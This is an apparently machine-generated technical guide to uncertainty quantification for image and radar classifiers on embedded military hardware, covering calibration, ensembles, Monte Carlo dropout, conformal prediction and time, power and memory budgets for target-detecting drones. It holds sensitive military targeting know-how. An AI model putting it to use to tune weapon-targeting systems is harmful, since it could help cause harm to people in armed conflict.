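# Choosing uncertainty quantification methods for classifiers on embedded military hardware

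## Classifiers, uncertainty and the limits of embedded hardware

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a radar image, to one class from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. Uncertainty quantification methods give each output a measure of how far a user can trust it.

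Armed forces want both the classifier and its uncertainty estimate to run on the drone, radar or ground sensor, because a link to a data centre may fail. In *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021), the US Army Research Laboratory described battlefields with destroyed platforms, broken communication links, infiltrated sensors that deliver bad data, and tight limits on resources. The Laboratory wanted a network that reports certainty only when it is right. An engineer or buyer has to judge how close a method comes to that aim and how much time, power and memory it uses.

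### From class scores to softmax values

A hypothetical classifier sorts images into three classes: tank, armoured personnel carrier and truck. An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines the features into one score per class. Running one input through the network is called a forward pass. Forward passes are the usual unit for comparing how much computation methods need, since a method that needs ten per image takes roughly ten times as much computation as the plain classifier.

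Suppose an image yields scores of 4 for tank, 2 for carrier and 1 for truck. The softmax function turns the scores *o* into numbers that look like probabilities:

p(class j) = exp(o_j) / Σ_i exp(o_i)

The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, which are positive and add up to one. Engineers usually read the largest, the softmax confidence, as the chance that the label is right.

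The softmax formula does not justify that reading. Subtracting 8 from every score gives −4, −6 and −7, but softmax still returns 0.844 because it depends only on the differences between scores. An image that fits all three classes badly can therefore get the same confidence as a good match. Doubling the original scores to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 0.980, although the ranking has not changed. Training can inflate confidence in this way. The usual explanation, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), is that large networks memorise their training images and drive the confidence up.

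Whether a confidence of 0.844 can be treated as a probability has to be measured. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that labels given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured calibration on ImageNet, a benchmark of civilian photographs. Older networks tended to be overconfident, as earlier studies had found, but newer ones tended to be underconfident, so a buyer cannot assume either. ConvNeXt, a recent network, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with a gap of 0.038. Correcting the confidence after training worked well on familiar images, but under severe image corruption it left one recent network worse calibrated than no correction at all.

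Softmax also assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption. Given a picture of a bulldozer, the hypothetical classifier must still divide all its probability among tank, carrier and truck. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, tested this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, by training a network on five of the vehicles and testing it on all ten. The largest softmax value separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well, but much less well when they swapped the two groups of five. Lee and Kim also picked the best threshold using the test data, which a fielded system cannot do. Softmax confidence is therefore a usable alarm for some of the unknown vehicles an enemy may choose to field and a bad one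 for others.

Theory also gives reason for concern, though its practical importance is disputed. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) showed that networks made of the most common components give arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far enough from the training data. The mechanism resembles the doubling of scores above, because scaling up the input also increases the scores. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that many such inputs are just scaled-up training examples, and that the problem looks alarming in a two-dimensional plot but does not carry over to images. The MSTAR experiment is a better guide for choosing a method.

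### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. For example, haze and motion blur in a photograph could make a tank look much like a personnel carrier to the hypothetical classifier, and more training images would not restore the lost detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A sharp photograph of a self-propelled gun would cause it if that type were absent from the training data, and training on labelled pictures of the gun would close the gap. Until then, the photograph is also an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training set.

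Softmax values can reveal the blur, for instance by splitting 0.49 to 0.47 between tank and carrier. For the gun, which has tracks and a turret, the same network may return 0.95 for tank. A common way to look for epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks separately and compare their outputs on the same image. Suppose four networks each give 0.5 to tank and 0.5 to carrier. Now suppose instead that two of them give 1.0 to tank and the other two give 1.0 to carrier. The average is the same in both cases. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads, tells them apart:

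entropy of the average = average of the networks' entropies + disagreement

Both averages have an entropy of 1 bit. When every network is undecided, each one's own entropy is also 1 bit, so there is no disagreement and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. When the networks confidently contradict each other, their own entropies are zero and the whole bit counts as epistemic. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats this as the standard decomposition. If all four networks label the gun a tank with full confidence, however, the disagreement is zero and the decomposition misses the error.

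The distinction is also less firm than it sounds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the split depends on the chosen model, since a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. For example, blur is noise to a network that receives one frame, but a network that receives ten may be able to recover some of the lost detail. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have used each of the two words for several incompatible quantities. It also argues that the disagreement term only estimates how much uncertainty new data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off. The two words still help in deciding what to do next (take another look at the blurred tank, refer the gun to an analyst), but a supplier who quotes an "epistemic uncertainty" should be able to state the formula used to calculate it.

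### Detectors and embedded devices

A classifier returns one list of class probabilities per image, which assumes the vehicle has already been cropped from the scene. An object detector also finds the vehicles. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), a civilian study with co-authors at Airbus, describes what a typical detector returns for each candidate object: four bounding-box coordinates, an objectness score between 0 and 1 for the presence of any object in the box, and a list of class probabilities. The detector's confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the class probability, so an objectness of 0.9 and a tank probability of 0.844 give a confidence of 0.76.

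A detector can produce thousands of boxes for one image. Software removes overlapping duplicates, then drops boxes whose confidence score is below a threshold. Zouzou and colleagues warn that this score often overstates or understates the true uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee. If the detector misses a tank, there is no box or score for a box-by-box method to examine, so a guarantee for a detector has to cover missed objects as well as wrong labels.

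Embedded hardware is a computer built into the platform, and three kinds matter here. The most capable is a small GPU module, a compact board with a graphics processor. *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026), a civilian review, recommends these modules for drones and robots that must detect objects in real time, though they generate heat and draw several watts. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture to suit a particular network. *FPGA-Accelerated RISC-V ISA Extensions for Efficient Neural Network Inference on Edge Devices* (2025) describes the choice among such devices as a trade-off between latency, power and programmability.

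Microcontrollers are at the bottom end of the range. They are small processors that execute instructions in sequence and run on milliwatts, and memory is their tightest limit. INT8 quantisation, which stores and computes a network's values as 8-bit integers, shrinks a network considerably, yet *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) finds that even the INT8 version of the compact MobileNetV2 needs 1.7 MB of working memory, while a typical microcontroller has 320 KB. The choice of device therefore narrows the choice of uncertainty method early. A GPU module may have time for several forward passes within the latency budget, the time allowed from sensor frame to finished output, while a microcontroller may barely manage one.

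### What each family of methods produces

Each of the main families of methods produces one or two of three outputs. A *better probability* is a class probability that is closer to how often the classifier is actually right. A *warning signal* is a number that rises when an input is unfamiliar or difficult, but is not a probability of error. A *prediction set* is a list of labels, such as "tank or personnel carrier", that should contain the true label at a rate the user chooses.

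| Method family | How it works | Forward passes per input | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Rescales a finished network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out images | One | Better probability |
| Deep ensemble | Averages several separately trained networks and measures their disagreement | One per network, commonly five in all | Better probability and warning signal |
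| Monte Carlo dropout | Repeats the pass through one network with units randomly switched off, so that the outputs vary | One per repetition | Better probability and warning signal |
| Bayesian approximation, such as last-layer Laplace | Replaces fixed weights with a distribution over weights; the last-layer version does so after training, for the final layer only | One for the last-layer version, several for most others | Better probability; warning signal from the spread |
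| Distance score | Measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images | One | Warning signal |
| Evidential network | Outputs a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single list | One | Warning signal, alongside a probability |
| Conformal prediction | Keeps every label that passes a threshold set on held-out labelled images | None beyond the underlying network's | Prediction set |

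On small devices, the third column often determines the choice of method. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, rejects ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as too slow for real-time robots and uses an evidential network instead. However, Gillis and Trappenberg report that evidential networks tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data unless their designers add a specific remedy. Distance scores address that case more directly. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), which studies radar images of ships, argues that distance scores are more reliable than softmax because they measure the distance from known examples, whereas softmax relies on class boundaries that did not have to account for unknown ships.

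### Checkable guarantees and benchmark scores

Of the methods in the table, only conformal prediction comes with a checkable guarantee: a stated probability bound whose conditions an engineer can list, and whose result an engineer can test on labelled data with a known margin of error. The user chooses a target error rate α, say 0.1, and the method promises that

P(the prediction set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

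Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this guarantee holds for any underlying model and for small samples, although a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases (the held-out labelled images) and the operational cases must leave their joint probability unchanged. Coverage can be tested by counting how often the sets contain the true label. If they do so in 900 of 1,000 fresh, independent images, coverage is 90%, give or take about two percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, so coverage can be 90% overall but much lower for one type of vehicle.

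A benchmark score gives a classifier's accuracy on one collection of images, but not the conditions under which that accuracy holds. The reasons for the accuracy may not hold for other images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, reached 99.1% on MSTAR with a modern network. He then blanked out the centre of every training and test image, removing the vehicle. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because the ground around each vehicle was enough to indicate its class. On ATRNet-STAR, a larger radar set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network trained on sandstone and bare-soil scenes scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes but 22.8% on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

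A conformal guarantee would also have stopped holding after the same move, because images of factories are not exchangeable with a calibration set from bare soil. But the user would have known beforehand to watch for a loss of exchangeability, and could have compared the actual coverage with the promised figure.

Conformal prediction needs only a score for each label, so it can be added to an ensemble, a dropout network or a plain softmax classifier, and the choice is often a combination of methods. The guaranteed coverage is the same in each case, but the size of the prediction sets depends on the underlying network. With a good network the set may contain only "tank", while with a weak one it may contain all three classes, which meets the guarantee but doesn't help the user.

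The sets also contain only labels from the known list, so no value of α below one will add "self-propelled gun" if the classifier has no such class. Shaya tested how gaps in the training data lead to wrong labels by training a network on ten vehicle types seen only at a radar depression angle of 15° and thirty types seen at both 15° and 60°. At 60°, the network labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the thirty. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. Either way, a prediction set alone is poor protection against an unfamiliar vehicle. A system likely to encounter one also needs a separate warning signal, and both must fit on the same device.

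## Setting the time, power and memory budget

An uncertainty method can use only the time, power and memory that the main network leaves free. An engineer can measure that remainder before considering any method, by running the finished classifier or detector on the actual board at the frame rate of the mission. The budget then comes down to three inequalities:

time: T_main + n × t_pass ≤ T_frame

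power: P_idle + f × (E_main + n × E_pass) ≤ P_max

memory: W + A + R ≤ M

T_frame is the interval between frames, T_main is the time for all the normal work on one frame, n is the number of extra forward passes per frame, and t_pass is the time for each extra pass. P_idle is the board's idle power, f is the frame rate, and the two E terms are the energy above idle for the normal work on one frame and for one extra pass. W, A and R are the memory used by the stored weights, the activations (the intermediate values that a pass must hold), and the operating system and other software. P_max and M are the board's power and memory limits. The device can run as many extra passes per frame as all three constraints allow. The latency budget also limits n and can be tighter than the frame interval.

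### Time left in each frame

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a post by the Swedish software company Scaleout, gives a rare set of timings from a military system. It describes a drone that found and pursued military vehicles in snow at −18 °C with all computing on board. The drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a GPU module. The post reports 30 frames a second, a speed of about 20 metres a second and a sustained latency of about 30 ms. Each frame lasts 33.3 ms, so about 3.3 ms is spare. If an extra pass also takes 30 ms, the spare time from nine frames would cover it, and ten would leave a little margin.

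Adding up spare time in this way ignores the delay to later frames. If the extra pass starts as soon as the detector finishes a frame, it occupies the GPU until 60 ms. The next frame arrives at 33.3 ms, but its result comes out at 90 ms, 57 ms after arrival instead of 30. The backlog shrinks by only 3.3 ms per frame, so eight frames in a row come out late. To avoid this, the software has to skip a frame or split the extra pass into slices of about 3 ms.

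Scaleout also set a latency target of 30 ms or less, because position errors grow with speed and delay. The drone has no spare time within that target. The 3.3 ms is available only after the detection has gone to the flight software, so an uncertainty estimate computed in that time would arrive later than the detection it qualifies.

All these figures are Scaleout's claims, which Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* repeats and attributes to the company. The post gives no worst-case time, power draw or memory use, and leaves unclear whether the 30 ms includes reading the camera.

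Independent civilian measurements on the same family of boards vary widely. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a study of drone imagery, timed the comparable YOLOv10n at 31.2 ms on an Orin Nano, using 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) tested a different small detector, YOLO26s, on the Orin Nano Super in its fastest power mode. A full call took 13.4 to 15.0 ms, including 6.2 ms for the network. That leaves at least 18.3 ms per frame, enough for two extra passes through the network. The detectors, software versions and power settings all differed, so neither figure can replace a measurement of the buyer's own system. Nvidia has designed a successor to the board, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aptiv supports NVIDIA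 Jetson Orin Nano 2 for edge AI systems*, and a buyer who changes boards would need to measure again.

A system with a high frame rate can still have high latency. After Dimitrovski and colleagues added video decoding, tracking and counting, their system could process 45 to 54 frames a second even though each frame took 122 to 158 ms, because the stages worked on different frames at the same time. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers about three metres in 158 ms.

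The worst case matters more than the average because the flight software has to act on late frames too. With a 30-frame-a-second input, the average interval between outputs in the same tests was 33.3 to 33.4 ms, but one interval in a hundred, or about one every three seconds, exceeded 37 to 39 ms, depending on the video. That delay of 4 to 6 ms is more than the Swedish drone has to spare. Tracking time also varied from 15 to 19 ms between videos. If the load rises with the number of objects in view, the least time will be left when the system has the most candidate targets to check. T_main should be the time taken by the slowest frame in a long and crowded test, plus some margin.

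### Energy and heat

Energy per call is power multiplied by time. Dimitrovski and colleagues measured a draw of about 12 W and 0.165 to 0.175 joules per image. The idle board drew 6.1 W, so processing used about 0.084 joules per image. At 30 frames a second, one extra full call per frame would add 2.5 W, or 1.3 watt-hours over a half-hour flight. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) gives the standard Orin Nano's rated range as 7 to 15 W. The normal call plus two extra calls per frame would draw about 13.7 W, which is within that range. But at 14 ms each, the three calls would take 42 ms, longer than the 33.3 ms available per frame, so time is the tighter limit on this board.

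Choosing a lower power setting can increase energy use. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) measured cucumbers with an Orin Nano in its 15 W and 7 W modes. The lower mode cut the average draw from 10.1 to 7.2 W, but the run took 446 seconds instead of 183, and the energy per cucumber rose from 42 to 73 joules. Most of the extra energy went to idle power, which the board draws for as long as the job lasts.

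Some published energy figures are calculated from a board's power limit instead of measured. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) calculates energy per frame by dividing the power limit of an Orin NX board by the frame rate. Its smallest detector ran at the same speed under 10 W and 15 W limits, yet the stated energy per frame rose from 0.229 to 0.346 joules because the limit was higher. A buyer should ask for the measured power draw.

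A processor that overheats partway through a mission can exceed its time budget because it throttles, or lowers its own clock speed. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a model that describes images in words began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its speed. A Jetson under a similar load levelled off below 65 °C. A slowdown like the Raspberry Pi's would increase the Swedish drone's detection time from 30 ms to 39 ms, and the detector would fall behind the camera. A one-minute benchmark, such as the one Dimitrovski and colleagues ran with a fan, cannot reveal this slowdown.

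The Swedish test took place in air that cools electronics well. Tom's Hardware reports that another Scaleout demonstration lasted less than 320 seconds, which may be too short for heat to build up. A surveillance drone in summer, or a ground sensor in a sealed case, needs a test as long as its mission, in its own housing and at the highest expected temperature. The budget should use the timings from the end of that test.

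### Memory on a drone module and on a microcontroller

Weight memory is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of YOLOv8n with 2.7 million weights on a larger Jetson. Those weights need 5.4 MB in FP16 and 2.7 MB in INT8. The running program takes far more memory. *A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition* (2026) reports 510 MB in FP16 and 315 MB in INT8 for its plate reader on an Orin Nano. Five FP16 programs of that size would take 2.6 GB of the board's 8 GB, though the real total could be lower because passes that run one after another can reuse the same activation memory.

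*TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty methods on the STM32L432KC, a microcontroller with 64 KB of working memory and 256 KB of program storage. Its image task was CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| | Jetson Orin Nano family | STM32L432KC microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 GB | 64 KB working memory, 256 KB storage |
| Power | 7–15 W rated for the standard board; about 12 W measured on the Super | Milliwatts |
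| Network tested | YOLO26s detector | Small CIFAR-10 classifier, 188 KB |
| Time for one forward pass | 6.2 ms | 291 ms |
| Room for several networks | Yes, if time allows | No |

The plain classifier takes 291 ms per pass on CIFAR-10, so the microcontroller handles about three images a second. The deep ensemble did not fit into memory. It did fit for an easier task, recognising spoken commands, but raised the time from 160 to 296 ms. Lamaakal and colleagues' method runs the network once and compares its output with the last few outputs. On CIFAR-10 it needed 298 ms and 201 KB, only slightly more than the plain classifier. One passage of their paper gives smaller savings over the ensembles than the tables do, which makes the exact percentages doubtful but does not cast doubt on the memory limit.

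Such a chip suits a ground sensor that sleeps most of the time. At an assumed draw of 20 mW, one pass uses about 6 millijoules, and running one every ten seconds draws an average of 0.6 mW. Battery energy limits how many passes it can run, because the sensor has seconds to spare between images.

### Making room for extra passes

The largest saving comes from running the uncertainty step only on image crops that may contain a target. Park and colleagues built a road-sign reader this way. A detector searches the full frame, and a classifier with only 18,000 weights reads each 48 × 48 pixel crop. Running the small classifier ten times takes far less computation than running the detector once.

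For a military example, suppose the Swedish drone passed each candidate to EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) timed that network at 3.2 ms on an Orin Nano. One pass on one candidate would fit into the spare 3.3 ms but leave only about 0.1 ms for cutting out and resizing the crop. In Park and colleagues' system, the detector took 2.1 ms but the whole frame took 9.7 ms, mainly because of resizing, box processing and cropping. The raptor study also ran three different classifiers together, which took 15.7 ms per image. The drone would have time to run such a trio on one candidate about every five frames.

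With crops, the extra time depends on the number of candidates, so the software needs a cap on how many it checks per frame. If it checks at most K candidates, each with n passes, the extra time is at most K × (t_crop + n × t_small), where t_crop is the handling time per crop and t_small is the time for one pass of the small classifier. The software also needs a rule for candidates above the cap, such as marking them as unchecked. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold lets the software check some vehicles that the detector would otherwise drop, but it also means the cap is reached sooner.

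Checking only some frames works when a target stays in view. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle visible for two seconds appears in 60 frames, so checking every tenth frame still examines it six times. These six checks are not independent evidence, because the frames look alike. At 20 metres a second, the drone also travels 6.7 metres between checks, so checking every tenth frame suits a search better than the last seconds of an approach.

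Batching means sending several inputs through the network together, so that the processor loads the weights and starts each layer once for the whole group. Crops from the same frame can form a batch without waiting for another frame. Batching successive frames delays the first frame by 33.3 ms for each additional frame. A batch also needs activation memory for each input. The Jetson detector timings above are for single images, so an engineer has to measure the gain from batching on the board.

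Ensemble members that share their early layers avoid repeating most of the computation. The network computes its features once, and several small final sections, called heads, each turn them into class scores. If one head takes 2% of a 30 ms pass, four extra heads add 2.4 ms, whereas four extra networks add 120 ms. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that an ensemble of final layers on one shared network ran faster than the other uncertainty methods he compared.

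However, the position of the heads affects both running time and memory use. Lamaakal and colleagues also tested an ensemble with heads attached partway through the network. This design has to keep intermediate values in memory and adds layers to each head. On the spoken-command task, it took 352 ms, compared with 296 ms for the separate networks.

### How compilation and quantisation change class scores

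Before running a network on a Jetson, engineers usually compile it with TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for merging layers and choosing number formats to suit the chip. Merging layers changes the order of the arithmetic and shorter number formats change the rounding, so both can shift the class scores. Dimitrovski and colleagues saw detection accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fall by 0.002 to 0.005 after compilation with 32-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers (FP16) made little further difference. In the raptor study, the FP16 classifier chose the same species as the 32-bit version for 1,881 of 1,882 images. That comparison covers only the top label, and the confidence score can change even when the label stays the same.

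INT8 has a larger effect. It rounds each value to a whole number of steps, and the step size is roughly the largest value divided by 127. In the YOLOv8n version that Park and colleagues tested, class scores shared one scale with box distances, which are much larger. The step was 0.47, which implies a largest value of about 60. In the earlier tank example, rounding with that step changes scores of 4, 2 and 1 to 4.23, 1.88 and 0.94, which raises the softmax confidence from 0.844 to 0.883.

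Rounding scores to coarse steps also distorts the disagreement between networks. If two networks give a tank scores of 4.0 and 4.2, both round to 4.23 and the disagreement disappears. Scores of 3.9 and 4.0 round to 3.76 and 4.23, which makes the difference almost five times as large. Park and colleagues avoided coarse rounding by keeping the detector's final outputs in FP16. When those outputs shared an INT8 scale, the share of signs the system read on public test images was 10.3 percentage points lower. Their small classifier lost no accuracy at 8 bits, so the damage depends on which values share a scale. Because the scores can change, a threshold applies only to the compiled network on which engineers set it.

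The speed gain from INT8 is uncertain too. INT8 cut the licence-plate reader's time from 11.2 to 6.8 ms per frame, but Dimitrovski and colleagues measured about 6.2 ms in both formats, and INT8 lowered accuracy by a further 0.02 to 0.035. In Park and colleagues' tests of a single network, INT8 cut the time from 3.96 to 3.01 ms when TensorRT chose where to convert between formats, but raised it to 4.30 ms when the network file fixed those points. The gain also depends on the chip. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found INT8 fastest on the Orin Nano but FP16 faster on the older Jetson Nano, which does not support INT8 for every layer.

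Compiled networks are fast partly because their operations and weights are fixed in advance, but Monte Carlo dropout needs a new random pattern of switched-off units on every pass. Compilers normally remove dropout because they treat it as a training step, so the engineer has to put it back, for instance by supplying the patterns as an extra input. Lamaakal and colleagues excluded the method from their microcontroller tests because it relies on a special dropout module that they considered impractical on such hardware.

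Fixed-function accelerators are stricter still because their circuits perform only a set list of operations. On the accelerator in Park and colleagues' Jetson, a detector with an unsuitable standard component ran 2.8 times slower and lost about 17 points of accuracy. A Bayesian network that draws new weights for each pass is also hard to run, because the device must load those weights each time and an INT8 scale chosen for one draw may not suit the next. Klein replaced the repeated draws with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance for every value. This was several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling on embedded ARM processors, but to run it, he had to write a library of new operations for the compiler.

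## Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

If the device has time for a few extra forward passes, it can run several versions of the classifier on the same image and compare their answers. A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off a different random set of units on each pass. Researchers have tested both methods mostly on civilian photographs and driving scenes, so the results suggest which method works better but not how well either would work on radar images or camouflaged vehicles.

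### How a deep ensemble works

The engineer first chooses the number of networks, M, commonly five. The networks have the same design and learn from the same labelled images, but each starts from different random weights. Training reduces the average penalty, −ln p(true class), which is 0.11 when a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gives 0.1. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which proposed using these ensembles to estimate uncertainty, recommended training with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose average is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities.

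On the device, each image goes through all M networks, and the software averages their probabilities for each class c:

p̄(c) = (1/M) × Σ p_m(c)

The averaging should come after softmax. Suppose one network gives tank 0.99 and carrier 0.01, while another gives 0.5 to each. The average probability for tank is 0.745. Averaging the class scores first and then applying softmax gives 0.909, which hides much of the second network's uncertainty. A supplier should therefore state whether the software averages before or after softmax.

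Different starting weights matter because many sets of weights fit the training images about equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that networks with different starting weights reach distinct solutions, separated by weights that perform poorly. The networks' predictions mostly agree on familiar images but can differ on unfamiliar ones.

An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, M stored sets of weights and M passes per image. On the Orin Nano Super, one pass through a small detector took 6.2 ms and the rest of the call took 7 to 9 ms. At that speed, three networks would need about 26 to 28 ms per frame. Five would need about 38 to 40 ms, which is more than the 33.3 ms between frames.

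### How Monte Carlo dropout works

Dropout began as a training technique. Each training step sets a random fraction of the network's units to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that if dropout is left on, the randomly thinned networks can be treated as approximate samples from the range of weights that the training data allow. The device runs the image through the network T times and averages the outputs with the same formula, using T in place of M.

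Monte Carlo dropout needs one training run, one stored network and T forward passes per image. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) used 128 passes, while *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri et al., 2026) used four and cited evidence of diminishing returns beyond that number. At 6.2 ms per pass, four passes take about 25 ms and 128 take about 0.8 seconds.

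Monte Carlo dropout gives noisy results when the number of passes, T, is small. If the predicted probability of "tank" has a standard deviation of 0.1 across passes, the average of four passes still has a standard deviation of 0.05. An image near an alarm threshold can trigger the alarm on one run and not on the next. A deep ensemble does not have this noise because its networks do not change between runs.

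The dropout rate, the fraction of units switched off, also affects the size of the uncertainty estimate. Raising the rate generally makes the passes differ more, even though the network has learned nothing new about the images. Engineers therefore have to tune the rate on held-out data, and they cannot compare disagreement scores from different dropout networks.

Applying dropout only to the last layers saves time because the device can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last ones. Results differ on how well this works. Ovadia and colleagues found that it did worse than the plain network on corrupted images. Gillis and Trappenberg cite another study in which it clearly improved on plain softmax but gave only part of the benefit of full dropout.

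### Measuring disagreement with mutual information

Researchers call the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition mutual information. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ H(p_m)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In a simple example, two networks must choose between tank and carrier.

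| Outputs of the two networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

All three pairs have the same average. As in the earlier four-network example, mutual information distinguishes networks whose predictions conflict from networks whose predictions are all uncertain.

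The third pair shows a weakness of mutual information, which is close to zero even though the networks choose different labels, because neither is confident. Gillis and Trappenberg report that critics of the measure have proposed comparing the networks in pairs instead. One such measure, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no upper limit and becomes unstable when a network gives some class a probability near zero. On an embedded device, INT8 rounding could turn a small probability into exactly zero and make the score infinite.

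The mutual information of an ensemble of M networks cannot exceed ln M, which is 0.69 nats for two networks and 1.61 for five. A threshold set in the laboratory on a five-network ensemble therefore needs resetting if only three networks fit on the drone.

### Tests on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods on data that differed from the training set. They trained classifiers on two photograph benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew, but the ensembles, which had ten networks each, degraded least. Dropout degraded more than the ensembles but less than temperature scaling, which rescales a finished network's confidence.

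The same study tested whether the ensemble performed better only because it was bigger. Doubling the number of filters per layer did not improve the plain or dropout networks under medium or heavy distortion. Using spare computation for one larger network may therefore not give the same protection as an ensemble. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, still helped.

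The ranking varied by task. On advertising data with more than 60% of the category values scrambled, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble. On handwritten digits, variational Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight, did best under heavy distortion. Most methods tested on digits also gave confident answers to images that were not digits.

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with four networks or four dropout passes, which is closer to what a GPU module can run. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five random seeds. They also tested BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. They used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar images and set the alarm threshold so that 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images would pass.

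| | Plain network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights (millions) | 11.17 | 11.17 | 44.71 | 11.22 |
| Training time (minutes) | 15 | 18 | 75 | 61 |
| Accuracy, clean images | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy, clean | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Accuracy, heavily corrupted images | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
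| Gap between confidence and accuracy, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Mutual information, house numbers | n/a | 0.122 | 0.277 | 0.010 |
| House numbers that passed as familiar | 31.8% | 32.4% | 19.9% | 29.7% |

Under heavy corruption, dropout improved calibration more than half as much as the ensemble did, without storing extra weights. It did not help detect the house numbers. However, Zamyatin and colleagues state that they switched dropout on only at test time, so a network trained with dropout might do better. The ensemble missed fewer house numbers than any other method, but it still missed one in five, and its confidence on corrupted images remained far from its accuracy.

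With newer networks, an ensemble can be less well calibrated than a single network. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained three Vision Transformers on ImageNet for the benchmark in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library. Combining them in an ensemble raised accuracy from 80.67% to 82.19% but also raised calibration error from 0.01 to 0.03. Averaging tends to lower confidence while accuracy rises, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks can end up underconfident. Temperature scaling brought the calibration error back to 0.01.

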